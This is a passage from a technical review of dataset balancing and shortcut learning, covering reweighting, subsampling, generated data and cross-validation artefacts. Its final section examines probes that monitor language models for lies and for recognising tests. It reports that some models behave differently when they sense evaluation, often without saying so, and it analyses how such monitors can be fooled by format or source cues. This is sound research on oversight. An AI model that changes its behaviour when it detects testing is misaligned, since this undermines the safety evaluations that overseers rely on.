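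Another option is to mask a suspected cue and measure how much performance changes. In *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?*, Yousefiramandi and Cooney (2026) tested whether classifiers trained on generated patent texts had merely learned to spot the names of the labels. One classifier kept at least 86 per cent of its gain from synthetic data across four checks, including masking the names. Another seemed to lose 95 per cent of its gain when they removed the names from the generator's instructions. They traced this loss, which would otherwise have looked like strong evidence of a shortcut, to a fault in numerical precision. Switching to a more precise calculation recovered 65 per cent of the lost performance.

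Replacement texts can also fail to match their specification. *CasualSynth* (2026) handles this with a program that extracts the facts from each text, compares them with the specification and sends corrections back to the model. The paper reports success rates above 96 per cent with 70-billion-parameter models.

### The guards in *Narrow Decision Models*

Antunes and colleagues build these tests into the program that generates their court communications. The program sets the labels first and then uses prepared phrases, which could contain cues to those labels. For example, if every communication without an injunction contained the word "denied", a classifier could learn to look for that word and ignore the rest of the text.

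Their main guard is a classifier trained on metadata, length and the presence of particular phrases. It must not predict a label better than a permutation null, and they plant cues to check that it can detect them. When a guard fails, they rewrite the responsible phrase or template, which corrects every communication built from it. For facts that determine a label, such as an injunction, they also require that no single word mark the opposite value.

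Some features predict the label for good reason, such as whether the institution is a party to the lawsuit. Suppose a set contains these communications:

| | Institution is a party | Institution is not a party |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns the institution | 400 | 100 |
| Does not concern it | 0 | 500 |

Party status alone gives the right answer for 900 of the 1,000 communications. An ordinary audit would reject the set for this, even though the evidence is legitimate. Antunes and colleagues instead allow the feature for this label only and add a conditional test among examples that share it, here the 600 communications in the right-hand column. It should be possible to separate the 100 from the 500 using the text but not the metadata. If the metadata separates them, there is a shortcut beyond the permitted one. If the text does not, the communications lack the evidence a classifier needs to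 learn the labels in that column.

AUROC is a better measure for this test than accuracy, because always answering "does not concern it" would be right for 500 of the 600. The same approach works for scams. A request to pay with gift cards is legitimate evidence, but among messages that contain one, length should not predict which are scams.

Antunes and colleagues acknowledge that the guards do not show whether the data are realistic. In their small validation, the model's scores still almost completely separated the two answers to the synthetic yes-or-no questions. This may be because the texts state the facts clearly, or because the phrases in every partition share a cue that the guards missed. A language model helped to draft those phrases, and no legal expert had reviewed them at the time of the validation.

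### Why a balanced set can score below chance

Balancing a set can make cross-validation misleading. Suppose a cell has five scams and five genuine messages, and a classifier learns only the majority class of each cell. If the developer holds out one scam, four scams and five genuine messages remain, so the classifier wrongly predicts "genuine". If the developer holds out a genuine message, the classifier wrongly predicts "scam". Testing every message this way gives an accuracy of 0 per cent, although the cell contains no information about the class.

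Holding out larger random samples reduces the effect but does not remove it. If the developer randomly holds out two of the ten messages in each cell, the two belong to the same class in four cases out of nine. Most of the remaining training messages then belong to the other class, so the classifier gets both held-out messages wrong. In the other five cases, the training messages are evenly split and the classifier can only guess. Its expected accuracy is 5/9 × 50 ≈ 28 per cent.

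Görgen and colleagues describe the same problem in brain imaging. In their example, a participant performs tasks A and B in each of four runs, in the order AB twice and BA twice. The brain signal depends only on the order, and is 10 in the first trial of a run and 20 in the second. Both tasks average 15 over the four runs, so counterbalancing has worked and a standard *t*-test finds no difference.

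Holding out the first run, in which A scored 10 and B scored 20, leaves A with scores of 10, 20 and 20 (mean 16.7) and B with 20, 10 and 10 (mean 13.3). A classifier that picks the nearer mean then wrongly assigns the held-out 10 to B and the held-out 20 to A. The same happens whichever run is held out, so accuracy is 0 per cent. Görgen and colleagues found accuracies significantly below chance in real scans from 17 people when they counterbalanced trial order and held out one run at a time.

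In cross-validation on a balanced set, a score below chance may result from how the developer divided the data rather than from a shortcut. This artefact can also cancel out the effect of a real cue, so a set that still reveals the class may score near chance.

The remedy is to hold out matched sets. With five scams and five genuine messages per cell, the developer can make five folds, each containing one scam and one genuine message from every cell. Four of each then remain in every cell for training, so no cell has a majority class to mislead the classifier. Matched pairs stay together in a fold for the same reason. In the imaging example, Görgen and colleagues held out one AB run and one BA run together, and accuracy returned to exactly 50 per cent. Choosing the order of each run at random also gave 50 per cent on average, but individual four-run experiments scored 0, 75 or 100 per cent,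 never 50.

One recommended check is to run the planned analysis on the design variables alone before collecting any data. For the scam set, that means giving the classifier only the cell numbers. If its accuracy differs from 50 per cent, the folds need fixing. A permutation null also offers some protection if the developer shuffles within cells and keeps the same folds, because the shuffled scores then fall below 50 per cent for the same reason as the real score.

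### Cues that a weak classifier misses

An audit that finds no cues rules out only those that its features and classifier could have detected. Proebsting and Poliak trained two classifiers on the human-written sentences without their captions. The first, which used only the presence or absence of each word, reached 64 per cent. BERT, which also uses word order and context, reached 72 per cent. An audit based on individual words would have underestimated how much the sentences revealed about the class, and a network trained on the full data could still use the cues that the audit missed.

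The gap on TruthfulQA is larger but harder to interpret. Namjoo and colleagues cite work in which a four-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned on the answers without the questions, reached 83 per cent, compared with 68.9 per cent for their six features. The model may have detected subtler differences in style, but it may also have used factual information learned earlier, since many false answers are recognisable without the question.

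To audit a set with a strong model, a developer can hide the part of the input that determines the class, as Proebsting and Poliak did with the captions. For the scam set, the developer would delete links, payment instructions and requests for passwords, then train a language model on what remains. Accuracy well above chance would justify a closer look but not automatic deletion, because the remaining text would still contain threats and false claims of authority, which are part of what makes a message a scam.

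## Balancing by generation compared with resampling and reweighting

A developer who already has real labelled data may not need a generator. Suppose a company has 1,000 real messages, and most of its scams happen to be in Spanish:

| | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Scam | 50 | 450 |
| Genuine | 450 | 50 |

The rule "Spanish means scam" is right for 900 of the 1,000 messages. The developer can break the link between Spanish and scams by discarding messages, weighting them or generating new ones.

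Discarding, also called subsampling, cuts every box to the size of the smallest. That leaves 50 messages in each box, or 200 in all, and wastes 80 per cent of the data.

Reweighting keeps every message but makes the rare combinations count more. A message of class *y* at nuisance level *z* gets the weight *p*(*y*) / *p*(*y* | *z*), the overall share of its class divided by the share of that class at its level. Half of all messages are scams, but 90 per cent of the Spanish ones are, so a Spanish scam gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56. A genuine Spanish message gets 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Training multiplies each message's loss by its weight, so every box counts as 250 messages. This gives the same balance as Puli and colleagues' nuisance-randomized distribution.

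Reweighting makes estimates less precise because 100 messages now carry half the total weight. A standard formula for effective sample size, (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*², gives 1,000² / 2,778 = 360, so estimates from the weighted set are roughly as precise as estimates from 360 equally weighted messages. That is still better than the 200 messages left after discarding. But if each small box held only 5 messages and each large one 495, a genuine Spanish message would have a weight of 50, and one mislabeled message in that box would count as much as 99 Spanish scams. If a small box were empty, it would contain no messages to reweight, and discarding would leave no data.

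Generation can fill even an empty box. Here the developer generates 400 English scams and 400 genuine Spanish messages, which brings every box to 450 without discarding any real data. But the generated Spanish messages are all genuine and the generated English ones are all scams, while the real messages keep their old pattern. A classifier that recognises the generator's style can apply the old rule to real messages and the opposite rule to generated ones. It would be right for 1,700 of the 1,800 messages, or 94 per cent, which is better than language alone did before the repair. Neither language nor origin predicts the class by itself, so this is another case of marginal balance.

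*From Fake to Real* (2023) reports that classifiers learn the differences between real and synthetic images when developers add synthetic images to a real dataset. Its remedy is to train on balanced synthetic images first and then on the real ones. Another remedy is to treat origin as a nuisance factor and balance the real and generated messages separately, for example by adding a balanced generated set to the 200 real messages left after discarding. A dataset made entirely by one generator avoids the problem, but it has to resemble real data closely enough to be useful.

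### Why weights can stop mattering

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, found that discarding examples worked better than reweighting them for large networks, although effective sample size would predict the opposite. They used two image datasets that are now standard. In CelebA, the task is to tell whether a celebrity has blond hair, and only 6 per cent of the blond celebrities are men. In Waterbirds, the task is to tell water birds from land birds, and 95 per cent of the training images show the bird against its usual background.

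In one experiment, networks of increasing size were trained on data weighted so that every group (a combination of class and nuisance level) counted equally. On CelebA, the smallest network was wrong on 25.6 per cent of test images in its worst group. Larger networks fitted the training data perfectly and had lower average error, but their worst-group error rose above 60 per cent.

For a linear classifier that can fit all its training data, reweighted training converges to the same max-margin solution as ordinary training. That solution requires a margin of at least 1 on every training example, whatever the example's weight, so reweighting the examples doesn't change it. Discarding examples removes some of these requirements, which can change the solution.

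In Sagawa and colleagues' theory, the target feature is noisy rather than perfect, and the classifier has to memorise any example that its chosen feature gets wrong. Suppose a set has 2,700 examples where the shortcut works and 300 where it fails, and noise makes the target feature wrong in a fifth of all examples. The classifier must memorise 300 examples if it uses the shortcut and 600 if it uses the target feature. Since memorising more examples takes larger weights, the max-margin solution favours the shortcut. If the developer discards 2,400 of the examples where the shortcut works, the classifier must still memorise 300 examples to use the shortcut, but only 120 to use the target feature.

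In a simulation by Sagawa and colleagues with 3,000 examples, 90 per cent of them in the majority, the largest models had a worst-group error of about 55 per cent, against 28.5 per cent for the best small model. When they made the groups equal in size and kept the total at 3,000, the large models did better than all the small ones. This improvement must come from the balance, since the amount of data didn't change.

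Balancing real datasets by subsampling also shrinks them, so they don't allow such a clean comparison. Equalising the groups left 3.4 per cent of CelebA and 4.6 per cent of Waterbirds. Even so, a large network trained on the CelebA subsample had a worst-group error of 15.1 per cent, compared with 25.6 per cent for the small network trained on all the reweighted data. Their average errors were 11.1 and 11.3 per cent.

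Later theory by Chaudhuri and colleagues, which *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) summarises, also explains why discarding data can help. A max-margin boundary depends on the most extreme examples, and a larger group tends to contain more of them, so unequal group sizes can shift the boundary away from its correct position.

### Simple balancing on four benchmarks

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared these simple methods with more specialised ones. Besides CelebA and Waterbirds, it used two text datasets: MultiNLI, where negation words are a shortcut to "contradiction", and CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic comments. It tested each method with 50 random combinations of training settings per dataset.

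| Method | Average worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 73.5 |
| Discard until classes are equal | 69.6 |
| Reweight classes | 76.2 |
| Reweight groups | 78.4 |
| Discard until groups are equal | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 |

Group DRO repeatedly shifts weight towards the group with the highest current loss. Its lead comes entirely from MultiNLI, where it scored 78.0 per cent and the two group-balancing methods scored just under 70. On the other three datasets, discarding averaged 82.2 per cent and group DRO 81.3. Discarding was also about seven times faster per pass through the data.

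Reweighting did well here, despite the earlier result, because the researchers could stop training early or penalise large weights. In runs with neither early stopping nor a strong penalty, reweighting groups lost 12 points and discarding lost 1.5. Reweighting in these experiments meant drawing rare examples more often, so stopping early left many of the common examples unused, as discarding does, even though rare ones had been repeated.

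Discarding images only to equalize the class totals was worse than doing nothing. Waterbirds has 3,682 land birds and 1,113 water birds, and 184 of the land birds are over water. Cutting the land birds to 1,113 at random leaves only about 56 of those 184, the images that best show that a water background doesn't mean a water bird. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) also finds that this hurts on Waterbirds. Repeating or upweighting the smaller class can fail too, because worst-group accuracy collapses in long training runs. The paper's explanation is that the network overfits to the rarest group in the smaller class, such as blond men in CelebA, because it is trained on those few images so often.

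The exception is MultiNLI, where making the groups equal in size discards most of the data. Only about 7 per cent of its sentence pairs contain one of the negation words, and the smallest of its six groups has 1,521 pairs. Cutting every group to that size leaves 9,126 of roughly 206,000 pairs, or 4 per cent. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that the harm from losing so much data outweighs the benefit of removing a shortcut that affects so little of it.

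Counterbalancing doesn't require cells of equal size, though. The developer could keep 1,521 pairs of each class with negation and 57,498 of each class without it. Negation would then not predict the class, and 86 per cent of the data would remain. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues did not test this version. However, the classifier would see few pairs with negation and might still do worse on them.

All these methods depend on knowing which group each example belongs to, especially for choosing the training settings. Choosing settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy lowered the scores in the table by 10 to 24 points. Inferred groups may be good enough for the balancing itself. In *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026), rebalancing on inferred groups raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3 to 80.8 per cent, although the method overestimated the number of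 minority images by about a factor of two. That result comes from a single training run on one dataset.

### Generated images against real ones at equal counts

A generator can supply new examples of a rare combination, whereas reweighting can only repeat the old ones. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, tested whether that helps when the number of images is the same. They assumed that nobody had labelled the nuisance factor, so they first had to infer the groups:

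1. CLIP, a pretrained image model, turns each training image into a list of numbers, and a clustering algorithm groups similar images within each class. Images with the same background tend to end up together.
2. Each cluster gets an invented word. Luo and colleagues fine-tune the image generator Stable Diffusion on prompts such as "a photo of [class], [invented word]", so that the word comes to stand for whatever the cluster's images share.
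3. A program merges clusters whose invented words have become nearly identical.
4. The generator makes the same number of images for each remaining cluster: 16 for Waterbirds and CelebA, and 6 for MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs with different objects in the background.

The classifier was a standard image network trained on the original, unbalanced images. Luo and colleagues froze all of it except the last linear layer, which turns the network's features into a prediction, and retrained that layer on a small balanced set. For the comparison, they made one such set from generated images and another from real training images, with the same inferred groups and the same counts. These are the worst-group accuracies, averaged over three runs:

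| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 73.2 | 44.6 | 64.2 |
| Last layer retrained on balanced real images | 80.8 | 69.0 | 67.9 |
| Last layer retrained on balanced generated images | 85.9 | 79.5 | 73.4 |

Balancing with real images already gives more than half of the total gain on Waterbirds and CelebA, and generated images add another 5 to 10 points. Luo and colleagues attribute the additional gain to randomness in which real images are kept from the larger groups. Another likely reason is that the network had already trained on the real images, so its features may fit them too closely for the last layer to learn much about unfamiliar images.

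A second comparison supports this explanation on Waterbirds. Luo and colleagues retrained the last layer on real images that the network had not seen, balanced by true group labels. Worst-group accuracy was 89.7 per cent, higher than with generated images. The same procedure gave only 62.8 per cent on CelebA, but they had simplified it to a single random selection of images. The full procedure, which repeats the selection, has a published result of 88.3 per cent on CelebA.

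Their complete system also adds generated images to the network's original training data. It reaches 89.5 per cent on Waterbirds, 85.7 on CelebA and 79.1 on MetaShift. The full procedure with real images and true labels reaches 92.9, 88.3 and 72.8 on the same datasets. *DDB* (2025), which repaints parts of real images and discards poor results, scored 93.0 per cent on Waterbirds and 85.8 on CelebA using group labels. Fresh real images from every group are therefore at least as good as generated ones on two of the three datasets. The generated images did better on MetaShift, whose test images have a background absent from training.

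*SAGE* also balances data less strictly than counterbalancing does. The algorithm clusters each class separately, which gives 39 groups on Waterbirds after merging, and then treats all groups equally. If eight of the water-bird groups had water backgrounds and four had land backgrounds, two thirds of the generated water birds would be over water. Nothing ensures that the same proportion of land birds would be.

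An experiment by Luo and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of how generated images are distributed. They added a fixed number of images from the same fine-tuned generator to the Waterbirds training set and did not retrain the last layer separately. Worst-group accuracy was 75.6 per cent when the images followed the original cluster proportions, 76.1 when every cluster was equally likely and 77.5 when rare clusters got more. This order is expected, but differences this small could be chance, because the original network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.2 points between runs. Images from the generator before fine-tuning lowered accuracy to 70.5 per cent, so adding synthetic data did not help by itself.

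### Rebalancing medical images

In medical data, rare combinations are often expensive to collect. Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas (2026), in *To do(x) or not to do(x)*, studied a classifier that detects pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. They selected training images so that the disease was correlated with the patient's sex. At a bias level of 0.9, for example, 90 per cent of the men were healthy and 90 per cent of the women had the disease.

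They then trained generators on the biased images and added one generated image for every real one, with the proportions reversed. Half the men and half the women in the combined set were therefore healthy. Some of the generated images were *counterfactuals* (edited versions of real X-rays), and others were entirely new.

The gains were modest. With no bias, training on real images gave an AUROC of 0.914 on ordinary test images. At a bias level of 0.95 this fell to 0.818, and generated images raised it to between 0.822 and 0.843, depending on the method. When every man was healthy and every woman ill, the AUROC was 0.503, and editing images according to a causal model raised it only to 0.527. A generator trained on data that lacks a combination of factors has no examples of that combination to learn from. If a dataset of code and prose lacks Spanish prose, a language model already trained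 on plenty of it is better placed to fill the gap.

Differences between the real and generated images could also have limited the gains. At a bias level of 0.9, sex predicts the disease correctly for 90 per cent of the real images, and the opposite rule works for 90 per cent of the generated ones. A network that can tell real images from generated ones can still use sex as a shortcut by applying the opposite rule to each. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test whether this happened.

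When the classifiers were trained with only a tenth of the labels, adding generated images raised their AUROC on X-rays from another collection, MIMIC, from 0.873 to between 0.890 and 0.897. With so few labels, generated images also raised AUROC by 0.01 to 0.03 on the original collection when there was no bias to correct, so some of the improvement on MIMIC probably comes from having more training images rather than from balance.

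Edited X-rays looked more realistic, but new ones were more varied, which mattered more when few labelled images were available. One method balanced patients' sex but strengthened the link between age and disease. It set each patient's age to fit the disease status, which made its healthy patients too young and its ill ones too old.

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, used the same disease, nuisance factor and X-ray collection, but balanced the data by repeating real images from the rare groups. In their training data, 95 per cent of the images fitted the shortcut. Repeating images raised AUROC from 0.79 to 0.88 on ordinary test images, and from 0.46 to 0.84 on images where the link between sex and disease was reversed.

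The figures are not strictly comparable with those of Ibrahim and colleagues because the networks and data splits differ, but they give no reason to prefer generated X-rays to repeated real ones. In long training runs, repetition has the same weakness as reweighting. Here the rebalanced network converged after only two passes through the data, so it may have had little time to memorise the repeated images.

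Müller and Berens mainly wanted to test *disentanglement*, which splits a network's internal representation into one part for the disease and another for the nuisance factor, and penalises statistical dependence between them. One such penalty, distance correlation, barely helped on its own, with an AUROC of 0.49 on the reversed X-rays. Combining it with repetition raised AUROC to 0.85, about the same as repetition alone. The combination helped more on retinal scans with an artificial noise pattern as the nuisance factor, where AUROC on reversed test images was 0.74 without correction, 0.90 with repetition and 0.98 with both.

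Rebalancing did not remove all information about the nuisance factor from the networks. A simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the disease part of the representation with 85 per cent accuracy before rebalancing, 67 per cent after it and 54 per cent with the penalty added. In Schrouff and colleagues' digit images, by contrast, balancing alone reduced the accuracy of predicting the nuisance factor to chance. One possible reason for the difference is that Müller and Berens also trained their networks to predict sex from the other part of the representation, so the networks had to encode it somewhere.

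### Breaking the link between phrases and labels

In text, it is easier to change one thing and leave the rest alone. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) uses SNLI, a dataset of about 550,000 sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither (neutral). A classifier given only the second sentence was right 61.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 33 per cent for guessing.

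Román Jaimes first looked for two-word phrases that give away the label, using the score

log(number of times the phrase occurs with the label) × log(*P*(label | phrase) / *P*(label))

"Nobody is" ranked first for contradiction, occurring in 1,784 contradictions and never with another label. GPT-5 mini then changed the label by editing a few words in the first sentence and leaving the second as it was. For instance, if the first sentence now puts the boys' trampoline inside, "The boys are outside" becomes false. Two language models checked each result, and Román Jaimes kept only the pairs both accepted.

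In the test set of originals and edited versions, the share of contradictions fell from 1.0 to 0.5 among pairs with "nobody is" and from 0.86 to 0.5 among pairs with "is sleeping". But because there are three labels, a phrase with a share of 0.5 can still help predict the label. The other half of the pairs with "nobody is" are implications, so none are neutral. The phrase "tall human" originally occurred only in neutral pairs. The same procedure would leave half of the pairs with that phrase neutral, compared with only a sixth of the combined set. To make the phrases uninformative, the developer would need to write a version of each pair for each of the three labels.

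Román Jaimes then fine-tuned a small language model that had already been trained on SNLI. The model labelled both the original and the edited pair correctly in 81.0 per cent of cases, up from 63.5 per cent before fine-tuning. Training only on these pairs lowered accuracy on ordinary SNLI from 89.4 to 84.1 per cent, but mixing in an equal number of random SNLI examples, redrawn for each pass, kept it at 88.4.

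Román Jaimes reports no results on an outside benchmark, so it is unclear whether the improvement transfers. The same pipeline produced the edited examples for both training and testing, so part of the gain could come from learning how GPT-5 mini edits sentences. Román Jaimes also does not compare the approach with discarding or reweighting examples.

There is some evidence that a similar method transfers to different data. *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* uses a language model to rewrite clinical notes as if another caregiver had written them, so that a classifier cannot rely on the writer to predict the diagnosis. On notes that differed from the training data, this gave higher accuracy than methods that change only the training objective. The paper also argues that such rewriting needs fewer examples than reweighting.

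### Keeping plentiful negatives

Balancing classes by discarding examples can look wasteful when one class is rare. A developer with ten scams and 1,000 genuine messages would have to discard 990 of the genuine ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) tested this on probes for spam emails and for dishonest answers by a language model, comparing sets with equal class totals to sets that kept many negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty).

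With one to ten positives, keeping the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on average for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains shrank to 0.000 and 0.007. The benefit did not clearly transfer to spam text messages from another source. With one to ten positives, AUROC on those messages rose by 0.012, but the share of spam caught at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate fell by about 3 points.

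This advice doesn't conflict with balancing across nuisance factors, since the independence proof only needs each class's share to be the same at every level of the factor, and the classes can differ in size. Suppose eight of the ten scams are in Spanish and two in English, and the genuine messages are split evenly between the languages. The developer can keep all 500 genuine Spanish messages and 125 of the English ones. Scams then make up 1.6 per cent of the messages in each language, and the set has 635 messages instead of the 20 it would have with equal classes.

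The developer can still give the two classes equal influence by weighting each scam 62.5 times as heavily as a genuine message. The scams then count as 500 messages in Spanish and 125 in English, the same as the genuine messages. Tyagi and Heimersheim used similar class weights for their linear probes. They also penalised large probe weights, which lets the class weights keep the effect they would lose in a large network trained without such a penalty. They did not balance any nuisance factors, so their experiment tests only the balancing of class totals.

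If a dataset contains only two English scams, reweighting them will teach the classifier little about English scams. When Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o mini write enough new spam to double the number of positives, AUROC rose by 0.026, about as much as when they doubled the number of real positives. Using generated spam to increase the positives tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse. Starting from ten real spam emails, a twentyfold increase means that 190 of the 200 positives are generated, while all the negatives are real. They suspect that the probes began to learn the generator's style. If so, having the same model write non-spam emails as well should make that style much less useful for identifying spam.

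## Transfer to real data: classifiers that monitor language models

Real lies and emergencies are scarce, so probes that monitor language models usually learn from contrived examples. Counterbalancing matters more for these probes than in most tasks, because they pick up almost any difference in style more readily than lying and similar properties. Researchers have tried to separate the class from nuisance factors in probes that detect tests, lies and high-stakes conversations.

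### Detecting tests

Some language models behave differently when they recognise that a prompt is a test, which makes safety tests less informative. A model's written output is an unreliable sign of this *evaluation awareness*. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite measurements by the UK AI Security Institute on two versions of Anthropic's Claude. When asked afterwards, the newer version identified tests 45.5 per cent of the time and the older one 12.5 per cent. Yet the newer version mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3 per cent of cases, compared with 11.0 per cent for the older one. Researchers have therefore looked for evaluation awareness in models' activations, using probes that distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary requests.

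Benchmark questions also look different from ordinary requests. Many are multiple-choice questions with a fixed layout, while users write more freely. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Viliana Devbunova varied context and format separately. The target property was the context, either evaluation or deployment (ordinary use), and the nuisance factor was the format:

| | Benchmark format | Casual format |
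|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Opening lines from MuTual, a test of reasoning about dialogues |
| Deployment | ShareGPT requests rewritten as benchmark questions | ShareGPT requests |

ShareGPT is a collection of conversations between users and ChatGPT. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, picked out the requests that could pass for questions from one of the three benchmarks and rewrote them in that benchmark's format.

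The ordinary probe was trained on only two of the boxes, benchmark-format evaluation and casual deployment, while the balanced probe was trained on all four. Both were logistic regressions on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token. The table gives the percentage of prompts in each box that each probe classified as evaluation.

| | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | Rewritten requests | Original requests |
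|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary probe | 98.8 | 0.0 | 94.5 | 0.0 |
| Balanced probe | 98.5 | 100.0 | 7.2 | 0.0 |

The ordinary probe had clearly learned format, since it got almost everything wrong in the two combinations of format and label missing from its training set. Layout mattered more than formality. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote the requests in an academic tone but left them free-form, the probe labelled almost none of them as evaluation.

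Length could have been a simpler explanation, because the benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters and the casual requests 113. Devbunova therefore matched the two kinds of prompt across 30 length bins, which gave 1,076 of each. This controls for length in the ordinary probe but not in the balanced one. The MuTual lines are shorter than the casual requests, and the rewritten requests are slightly longer than the benchmark questions. Deployment prompts thus tend to be longer in both formats, and length still partly predicts the class.

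Some of the rewrites also contained answers, for instance in a completed "Answer:" field, and this made the format shortcut seem much weaker than it was. The ordinary probe labelled 55 to 70 per cent of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before Devbunova removed the answers, and 94 to 95 per cent afterwards. Real benchmark prompts don't include the answer, so the leaked answers had probably made the rewrites look less like benchmark questions.

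### Context or source

The balanced probe's results are much weaker evidence that it learned context, because the prompts are balanced for format but not for source or writer. Every deployment prompt comes from ShareGPT and no evaluation prompt does, so a probe could classify all four boxes correctly by detecting the subjects or phrasing typical of ShareGPT requests. In the benchmark column, DeepSeek-V3 wrote every deployment prompt and none of the evaluation prompts, so its style is another possible cue.

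The MuTual result makes this a real possibility. The opening line of a dialogue, without the question that follows it, contains little to mark it as a test, and Devbunova describes these lines as only a proxy for casual evaluation. A probe that labels all of them as evaluation has more likely learned to recognise MuTual than to recognise evaluation.

Scoring the balanced probe on a random fifth of the same four-box collection could not reveal this. The split may also have put some requests in the training set and their rewrites in the test set. Leaving out whole datasets is a harder test. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites work by Fomin in which AUROC for detecting malicious prompts was 8 to 16 points lower on datasets left out of training than in ordinary cross-validation. However, Fomin did not find that dataset shortcuts caused the gap, so such a drop doesn't prove that a probe relied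 on the source.

Devbunova ran one test on outside data, using 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing models. Both probes labelled all of them as deployment. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the probes are meant to detect where a prompt came from or whether the model recognises it as a test. If the target is the prompt's origin, every label is wrong, since all the prompts come from benchmarks.

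These can differ widely. Donnelly and colleagues trained another model, Qwen3.5-27B, to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it takes a prompt for a test. With no system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), it added the symbol for 90.8 per cent of MMLU questions but for none of the HarmBench requests. If Llama responds similarly, a probe that tracks whether the model thinks it is being tested should not flag HarmBench either. They also tested ten probes built on the original Qwen model, using the symbol as the label, and none recovered it reliably.

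The 2 × 2 experiment is therefore better evidence that unbalanced data fails than that balance helps. The balanced probe had trained on two kinds of prompt that the ordinary probe had not, so its improvement reflects both balance and wider coverage. A cleaner comparison would train both probes on all four boxes with the same total number of prompts. One training set would split the classes equally within each format, and the other would split them, say, 90 to 10. The test prompts would come from new sources.

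### Later work on format and context

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) reused the prompts from the 2 × 2 design but asked models directly whether each prompt was a test. The best of 32 runs had an AUROC of 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B, the model in the original study, scored 0.491 on these prompts and 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts. It mostly relied on format, labelling benchmark-style deployment prompts as tests.

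Yet the balanced probe separated the same kinds of prompt almost perfectly using that model's activations. The activations may contain information about context that the model doesn't use in its answers, or the probe may have recognised the prompts' sources.

Probes trained on different data help somewhat to decide between these explanations, because they could not have learned which class goes with ShareGPT. Nayan and colleagues trained such probes on prompts that either announce a test or present ordinary use, then applied them to the 2 × 2 prompts. Across ten Gemma models, AUROC at the best layer ranged from 0.631 to 0.752. These figures are biased upward because they come from choosing the best of dozens of layers on the test data. Averaged over layers, AUROC ranged from 0.459 to 0.601. This would be expected if much of the balanced probe's success came from differences between the sources,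 though the comparison involves different models and a different way of building the probe.

Nayan and colleagues argue that the activations encode context regardless of format. In one experiment, a probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 after they altered the test prompts in ways that lowered the model's own accuracy from 58 per cent to as little as 34 per cent. But these alterations add the same text to both classes, such as a statement that the assistant is being tested, so any difference in format between the classes remains.

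The 400 items in that dataset are synthetic multiple-choice questions for the test class and real user requests for the other. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, found that surface form alone largely separates the two classes, and that a direction with no information about evaluation still reproduces a substantial part of published probe scores.

Noël also built probes from data in which both classes contain the same tasks and only the surrounding words differ. Combining six wordings that present a task as a test with six that present it as ordinary use gave 36 pairs. Each probe direction was the difference between the average activations for the two wordings in a pair. Directions built from the same pair but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had a similarity of only 0.37, an angle of about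 68 degrees.

The choice of wording could even reverse the conclusion about whether evaluation awareness rises with model size, a question on which earlier studies had disagreed. Noël used one wording for the test prompts and three different wordings for ordinary use, and obtained correlations between awareness and size of +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82 on the same four models.

Using the same tasks in every class removes every nuisance factor in the task text. But if each class has only one wording, the wording reveals the class, and adding more tasks barely helps. Noël estimates the reliability of comparisons between models, on a scale from 0 to 1, at 0.018 with one pair of wordings. Unlimited tasks would raise this to 0.021, and unlimited wordings to 0.541. Deception probes seem to have the same weakness. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) attribute 70.6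 per cent of the variance in the probes' performance to the choice of contrasting instructions.

Even a carefully matched training set can contain a shortcut if it is small. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses a probe built from 16 pairs of prompts, with each pair matched for style, length and topic, and tests it on four separate datasets. This makes a shortcut based on length or topic unlikely, but the probe could still rely on phrases that signal a test.

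A word-count audit measures how well the text alone predicts the labels. Abdelnabi and Salem trained a probe on a model's reasoning to find sentences in which the model seemed to recognise a test, and reported 95.1 per cent accuracy. *PRISM* (2026) reports that a classifier using only word counts reaches 96.5 per cent on the same data, mainly from words such as "test" and "hypothetical". These words are reasonable evidence of what a sentence is about. The result shows only that the probe's accuracy is not evidence of an internal state beyond the words.

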